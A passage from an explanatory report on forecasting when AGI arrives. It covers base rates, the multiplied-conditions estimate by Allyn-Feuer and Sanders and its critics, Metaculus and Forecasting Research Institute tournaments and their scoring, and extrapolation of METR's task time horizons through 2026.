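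Averaging is the other common approach. When Epoch AI's staff rated five models by how much they trusted them, Cotra's got half of the total weight and Davidson's got 28 percent. The weighted average had a median of 2089, decades later than the median of Cotra's model. Averaging makes sense if the weight on the base rate is the probability that the detailed models are worthless, since forecasters would then have only the base rate to use. But that weight ought to shrink as the detailed models are tested.

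Base rates predict poorly when the process behind them changes. The rate of 1 in 170 a year for mathematical conjectures comes from problems that people worked on without today's AI, so a forecaster who knew how quickly AI was improving at mathematics had good reason to drop that rate.

Detailed evidence has a drawback too, because people overreact to it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts that AGI would arrive soon became popular in the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models were released, then lost favor in the second half of the year and returned in early 2026. AI improved fairly steadily throughout. Using a base rate would have kept forecasters from changing their forecasts so much each time. As of December 2026, though, there is so much direct evidence about AI that a rule that ignores it deserves little weight for dates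 in the next few years. Such a rule deserves more weight for the 2060s and later, which matter mainly if the present approach stalls.

### Ten conditions multiplied together

Instead of finding one base rate for the whole goal, a forecaster can split the goal into conditions and estimate each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. They set a high bar: AI has to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They gave each condition a chance of being met by 2043, assuming that the world had met the ones before it:

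| Condition | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
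| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The result is a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043, but neither man was dismissive of AI in the long run. Sanders points out that they gave transformative AGI a 41 percent chance by 2100, and that they thought a less demanding kind of AGI was much more likely by 2043.

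Multiplying is correct if each chance takes account of the earlier steps, but people are bad at imagining a world in which several unlikely things have already happened. Suppose a goal has five steps, and each has a 90 percent chance if technology advances fast and a 10 percent chance if it advances slowly. If fast and slow are equally likely, each step considered alone has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying 50 percent by itself five times gives 3 percent. The true chance is about 30 percent, because success at the first step is strong evidence that technology is advancing fast, which makes the later steps more likely. Given that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chances to multiply are 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 percent.

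Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The best-known case is from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate. Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so a 2 percent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. Critics of the idea fairly reply that its supporters have only a handful of such cases, and nobody seems to have checked whether forecasts of this kind are generally too low.

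The number of steps also affects the result. Ten steps at 58 percent each multiply to 0.4 percent, ten at 79 percent to about 10 percent, and ten at 93 percent to about 50 percent. Few people are comfortable assigning 93 percent to any claim about the 2040s, so a long list of steps almost guarantees a low estimate.

### The objections and the replies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected these complaints. They said they had chosen steps general enough to cover any likely path, and had adjusted each probability to account for the earlier steps. Their 46 percent estimate for chips and power, for example, was far higher than it would have been for a world without advanced AI. They also raised their estimates of the risks from war and regulation, because they thought a world close to AGI would be more dangerous.

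The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, drew a long debate. Paul Christiano argued that most of the steps weren't necessary, because progress in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and smarter AI can manage with worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the correct answer is one half.

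Sanders answered that the comparison didn't apply because they had multiplied conditional probabilities. But if AI can succeed without one of the steps, even a product of carefully estimated conditional probabilities leaves out the cases where it succeeds that way.

Another reader noticed that the list has five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. The reader added three, such as an international race to build AGI, and gave each a 5 percent chance of being enough to bring AGI before 2043, which raised the total probability to about 14 percent. Five percent seems high for a world that would otherwise miss the date by decades, but even 1 percent each gives a total of about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that adding such events was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers. He also accepted that they might have set the risk from a war over Taiwan too high, since Taiwan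 would matter less if chip factories had been built everywhere, as the fifth step assumes.

The lowest number in the chain, 16 percent for cost, depends on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, with a wide range around that for what an AGI would need. In 2026, $25 an hour is enough to rent about a dozen H100 chips, which together perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 10,000 to 100,000 times too few. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, that is already ten times what is needed. Christiano pointed out that if the higher figure were right, matching human vision should have taken millions of times more computing power than anyone had used, yet AI was already matching people on many visual tasks.

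Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, and it includes physical work, which AI still needs better robots to do. But progress since 2023 has been much faster than the forecast's early steps implied. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

Cognitive work doesn't need the robots, and without that step the original numbers give 0.7 percent. If AI now looks certain to meet the conditions on algorithms, learning and cost, the figure rises to 17 percent, and if the supply of chips and power is also certain, it rises to 38 percent. That 38 percent is the chance of avoiding all five derailments, and it should rise too. Sanders had explained that a war or a depression could easily push AGI past 2043 because he expected it to arrive late in the period, if at all.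 If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a war would have to delay it by thirteen years.

### Either deep learning or something new

Yudkowsky's 2021 argument against Cotra's date has the opposite form. As Alexander restates it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would succeed early or researchers would find a better method in the meantime.

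This too multiplies chances, but the result is the chance that AI arrives late. For AI to come as late as Cotra expected, deep learning has to be slow and the search for alternatives has to fail for thirty years. If each has a 50 percent chance, a late arrival has a 25 percent chance. Again, the second probability has to be conditional on the first event. Deep learning might be slow because general intelligence needs an enormous amount of computing by any method, in which case the alternatives would probably be slow as well. If the alternatives have an 80 percent chance of failing given that deep learning is slow, the chance of a late arrival is 40 percent.

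Arguments of this form can therefore go wrong in the same way as multiplying the ten conditions. Someone who lists ten ways for AI to arrive early, and gives each a 20 percent chance, can multiply the ten probabilities of failure and conclude that an early arrival is 89 percent likely. If all ten depend on the same thing, the real figure could be as low as 20 percent.

Yudkowsky's version is less exposed to this, partly because it has only two parts. There is also a reason to expect the second to work when the first doesn't, since the longer deep learning took, the more time people would have to look for something else. But Cotra's forecast already included steady improvement in algorithms and considered the chance of a breakthrough, so she had counted part of the second possibility.

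So far the first possibility has come true. Deep learning produced results early, and Alexander judges that Yudkowsky's reasoning was basically right. It was more accurate about the direction than both Cotra's median and the ten conditions. But Yudkowsky had expected a change of method to make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant, and the progress came from the method she had modeled. His argument also gave no date more specific than "before the 2050s", which is as consistent with 2045 as with 2027.

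## Forecasting platforms and tournaments, and how they have scored

Base rates, brain anchors and lists of conditions lead to dates decades apart, so anyone who wants a single forecast has to decide how much to trust each method. Forecasting platforms ask many people to make that judgment and combine their answers. Unlike surveys of researchers, they also score each person's forecasts against what happened.

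### From many answers to one distribution

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, users answer a question about a date by drawing a probability curve over possible dates. The site averages these curves, giving more weight to recent ones, and reports the median of the result. It also scores its users, which gives them a reason to revise old forecasts (The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*).

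Manifold is a play-money prediction market. A share in "AI will do this by 2030" pays one unit if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. Anyone who thinks the chance is 60 percent expects to gain by buying at 0.40, and their buying pushes the price up, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. Each market gives one probability, so a full distribution over dates requires a series of markets with different deadlines.

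Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong results on Metaculus and in contests. In January 2023, eight of them estimated when an AI would pass an especially hard version of the Turing test. Epoch AI pooled their probability distributions using the geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2043. In September 2022, before its members moved away from outside-view models, the team had forecast a later date. Its forecasts may be earlier than those of other forecasting teams because its members are unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out.

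A good scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70 percent chance. If they report 70 percent, their expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. Reporting 90 percent lowers it to −0.76, and a cautious 50 percent lowers it to −0.69. For dates, the rule uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true date, so a forecaster with a narrow curve scores very well if the true date falls near its peak and terribly if it falls far outside.

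### Metaculus's dates for general AI

Metaculus has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about general AI. These are the medians, with the 2022 figures from Hadshar and the latest ones from Metaculus itself:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Most of the change in the forecast dates came early. In early 2020, the forecast date for weakly general AI was around 2051. One group of forecasters noted in 2022 that the date for general AI had just moved fifteen years earlier, to 2042. In mid-2026, the middle half of the forecast distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

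Metaculus's criteria for general AI include a physical task and leave out some of the demands of cognitive work. According to Longterm Wiki, the criteria are a hard Turing test, exam questions in many subjects, programming problems and a robotics test that requires assembling a model car. An AI that could do all office work might therefore fail the robotics test. An AI could also pass all four tests without being able to do an office job, because none of them lasts for weeks or involves colleagues who change their minds.

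The easier question requires that the same system also learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game that AI companies have little reason to train their best models on. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests.

The two dates also fit badly with a third Metaculus forecast, that superintelligence will follow weakly general AI after about 28 months. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before general AI. Medians of lopsided distributions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, nobody seems to be checking that the answers are consistent.

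### Questions that take decades to settle

Someone who forecasts general AI for 2050 may wait more than twenty years for a score and can't use it to improve in the meantime, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. The long wait also weakens the reward for accuracy. If a trader can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in twenty years is worth only 38 cents today, so market prices can stay well below the true probability. Manifold uses play money, but a long bet there still ties up a stake that could go into bets that resolve next month. Copying the current median takes seconds, and a week of work on the question brings no benefit for years.

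Early accuracy scores can also mislead when a question asks when something will happen. Such a question can be scored only once the event happens, so the first ones scored are about events that happened early, and forecasts of those events will tend to look too late. Questions that ask what AI will score on a test on a fixed date avoid this problem, and they provide most of the useful evidence about forecasters.

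Another solution is to ask forecasters what a panel will later agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, does this for some of its long-range questions. This method gives a vague question a definite answer, but the forecasts are easy to misread. The institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader noticed that both had presented predictions of the panel's verdict as predictions about AI.

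### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. It brought together 89 experts on AI and other dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They worked in teams and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. They made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT was released.

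The superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and the experts 2046, for an "advanced AI" that passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. Participants also forecast whether Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and 21 percent by 2050, and the experts gave it 3 and 46 percent. Only nine AI specialists answered the first question and five the second. Wording mattered here too. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. The superforecasters gave this only a 13 percent chance by 2070, compared with 21 percent by 2050 on the Bostrom question.

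By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
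| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2021 a researcher commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *AI Forecasting* (2023) reports that the actual scores were far into the upper tail of those forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. But individuals did no better than two simple rules: assuming nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Such rules are hard to beat on questions about rare events or things that change slowly, and many of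 the questions were of this kind.

### The continuing panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since the summer of 2025. In early forecasts published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

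LEAP's definition of AGI is closer to the automation of cognitive work than Metaculus's. It requires a commercially available system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

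Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2065. Without that assumption, someone with exactly these views would reach a 50 percent chance only around 2057.

The panel also forecast the 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. If it kept growing at the pace forecast through 2026, it would reach eight hours around September 2027, so the experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. The superforecasters expected a much smaller slowdown, with the horizon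 reaching eight hours in 2028. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a model that Anthropic had announced in April.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd, a LEAP panelist, scored his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI reached 94 percent by September. He expected 23 percent on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, however, seemed on track.

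Todd gives two reasons for his misses. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had thought of progress as adding a few percentage points at a time. On these tests, going from 10 to 20 percent is often no harder than going from 2 to 4, so low scores can climb very quickly.

Forecasts about work were more accurate. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The superforecasters underestimated revenue, however. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

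A more bullish crowd did better on the tests. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, half of whom expected High-Level Machine Intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, forecast where things would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
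| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 percent, before 2025 began and while the survey was still open. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score already beat the median forecast for the whole of 2025 among those who had answered before the announcement.

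### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have also overestimated progress, though less often in test scores. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected machines to capture at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. An analysis of a Metaculus AI tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was at one point January 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of that month.

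By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by public figures, and four had missed. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, came true.

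Todd rates predictions by the heads of AI companies more favorably than the ledger does. He finds that what they promised within six months usually arrived in six to eighteen months. The ledger covers the most prominent claims and scores each as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts as a miss.

### What a good record is worth

The tournament results are weaker evidence for trusting AI experts over superforecasters on AI than they appear, because all four outcomes in the 2022 table depended on how fast language models improved. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, which would favor the experts by 65 to 1. In the extreme case, where AI good enough for olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores too, the combined probability is just the probability of olympiad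 gold. That was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts, a ratio below 4 to 1.

The same caution applies to the forecasts for 2025 and 2026. Several were too low, but they cover about two years and largely the same models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be. Someone checking Simon's and Minsky's predictions in the 1970s would instead have concluded that forecasters overestimated AI progress.

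Skill on short-run questions also doesn't carry over in any obvious way to predicting when full automation will happen. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about automation if one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what makes a job hard. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

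Forecasters who have repeatedly erred in one direction have reason to correct for it. If they expect their date to be earlier again next year, they should move it now. In November 2026, Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) connects the new wave of early dates to signs that AI is speeding up research. Six months before Sentinel's change, LEAP's experts had given 2050 for AGI. The definitions differ, but superhuman AI sounds harder to achieve than AGI, so the difference in definitions can't explain why Sentinel's date is two decades earlier.

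## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can finish

Test scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't go above 100 percent, and AI is already close to that limit on tests such as FrontierMath. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can finish by how long they take a person, has no such limit. It has grown quickly since 2019, and forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AI will finish tasks that take a person weeks or months.

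### Timing people, then testing models

METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version with a more accurate title, describe 170 tasks, mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. These are some of them:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
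|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

To find these times, METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as a task's length, and its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure.

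The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 percent when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 80 percent. The chance of success plotted against the logarithm of t is an S-shaped logistic curve.

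OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for AI, so a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI lengthens every model's horizon but leaves the growth rate much the same. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given length only about two years later than the trend predicts.

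A two-hour horizon, which people often misread, refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. AI usually finishes them much faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task instead of being even on each one (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

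### From two seconds to a working week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table combines its estimates with the original estimate of GPT-2's horizon and two later results, one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from Tokenfeed.

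| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

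The new tasks made recent progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell by about a third, and GPT-5's rose by about half. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate that correction.

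METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. An increase from 16 hours in March to 40 by November would be slower than that, but the two figures come from different tasks, and the interval for Mythos Preview already included 40 hours.

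Forecasters who expected the trend to continue have tended to be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. She had raised it from 20 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave only a 20 percent chance to a horizon of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached half of her median. A horizon of a working week by November is about what she had expected only in a fast year.

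### Working out a date

The time until AI reaches a given horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(target/current). Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7. The first two rows below start from 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and use doubling times of 105 days, close to the recent rate, and 210 days, close to the original one.

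| Assumption | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 105 days | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Doubling every 210 days | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| Doubling every 105 days, at 80% reliability | November 2027 | November 2028 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The faster rate moves that date at least a year earlier.

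As in the forecasts based on computing power, the starting point matters less than the growth rate. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval, the dates in the first row move about three months later. If it was 55 hours, they move six months earlier. At half the growth rate, the horizon reaches a working year two years later.

The third row starts from Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon, which METR measured at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier models. Both horizons had doubled at nearly the same rate, which suggests that AI reaches 80 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about eight months after it reaches 50 percent.

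### Whether growth is faster than exponential

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but the doubling time in METR's figures has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. If doubling times keep shrinking, the horizon grows faster than any exponential and can become infinite by a fixed date.

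For example, suppose that the first doubling after March 2026 takes 105 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. AI would reach tasks that take a working month in January 2027 and tasks that take a working year in September 2027. The infinitely many doublings would take a total of 105/0.1 = 1,050 days, so AI would be able to finish a task of any length by the end of January 2029.

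There is a decent argument that an AI might have no particular task length at which it starts to fail. Someone who can run a six-month project can usually run a twelve-month one, because both need the same skills of planning, checking and recovering from mistakes. Going from one minute to two may therefore require more new ability than going from one year to two, and an AI with all of those skills might be able to keep going at any length. Kwa and colleagues saw some of these skills improve. In a sample of failed runs, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, while the later o1 model did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its 32.

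METR fits an exponential because it matched the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also sees no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. But it compared these curves on models released up to March 2025, before most of the faster growth, so the comparison is weak evidence about which curve fits growth in 2026.

Some early tests went against faster-than-exponential growth. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reported that its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. A reader there objected that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* showed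 four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right that this wouldn't happen, but Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes a few months later suggests the curve was too early by months, not years.

The shape of the trend is harder to judge because METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small improvement can therefore take a model from finishing 3-minute tasks to finishing 30-minute tasks, but getting from there to 5-hour tasks takes a much larger one.

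AI crossed that easy stretch between 2024 and early 2025, as METR's horizons went from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This probably made the growth since 2024 look faster than it was, but it can't fully explain the speed, because the horizon kept rising quickly well past the easy stretch. It went from 2 hours to 16 hours between April 2025 and March 2026, doubling about every 110 days, the same as the latest estimate. So far the evidence fits a switch to a faster exponential around 2024 better than doubling times that keep shrinking, although the two would be hard to tell apart over so short a period.

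### Whose hours they are

The people METR timed, whom it calls baseliners, were skilled but unfamiliar with the project, like new contractors. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters, using real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An AI with a 16-hour horizon might therefore be able to do only what someone who knows the job can do in one to three hours.

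The baseliners also failed often, in 272 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR left these failures out of its times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that half the people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the baseliners were faster or slower than usual by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

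That supports METR's view that the growth rate is more reliable than the level. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the rate. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and METR has underestimated both the horizons of recent models and how fast horizons have grown.

### Tasks with a clear right answer

Unlike most office work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can score. In an office, a manager's instructions may be vague, a colleague may change the requirements halfway through, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. AI companies can also train models more easily on problems with answers that a computer can check, so AI may improve fastest on the kind of task that METR can measure.

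Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on both. This is evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy problems, but even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring. In later work, METR found that AI's success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

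The November update includes tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these judgment tasks to fit a trend.

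Time horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length. METR found exponential trends in several fields outside its main tasks, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate set of machine learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. Its horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's, but it relies on a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. On the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only 70 days, perhaps because the people who estimated the human times underestimated how long the easier tasks take.

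If AI's horizon in some line of work is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that work is 6.6 doublings behind. The delay is about two years if the horizon doubles every 105 days, and nearly four if it doubles every 210 days. It could be much longer if AI companies can't train AI on that work as they do on software.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is already large within AI research. Using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI, he calculated 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also thinks the gap is growing.

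However, the longer estimates in his comparison are time horizons converted from a general index of test scores, not METR's measurements. If the companies' staff judged task length by their own speed, the difference between contractors and maintainers could also explain much of the gap.

Another objection, which Naam discusses, is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15 percent of all tasks were impossible, whatever their length, the AI would need to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On the curve that fits Mythos Preview's two horizons, that would cut its 80 percent horizon from about three hours to 36 minutes without any change in its ability. Naam's figures are still good evidence that METR's hours don't translate directly into hours of a researcher's work, but weak evidence about the exact ratio.

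### What horizon would count as automation

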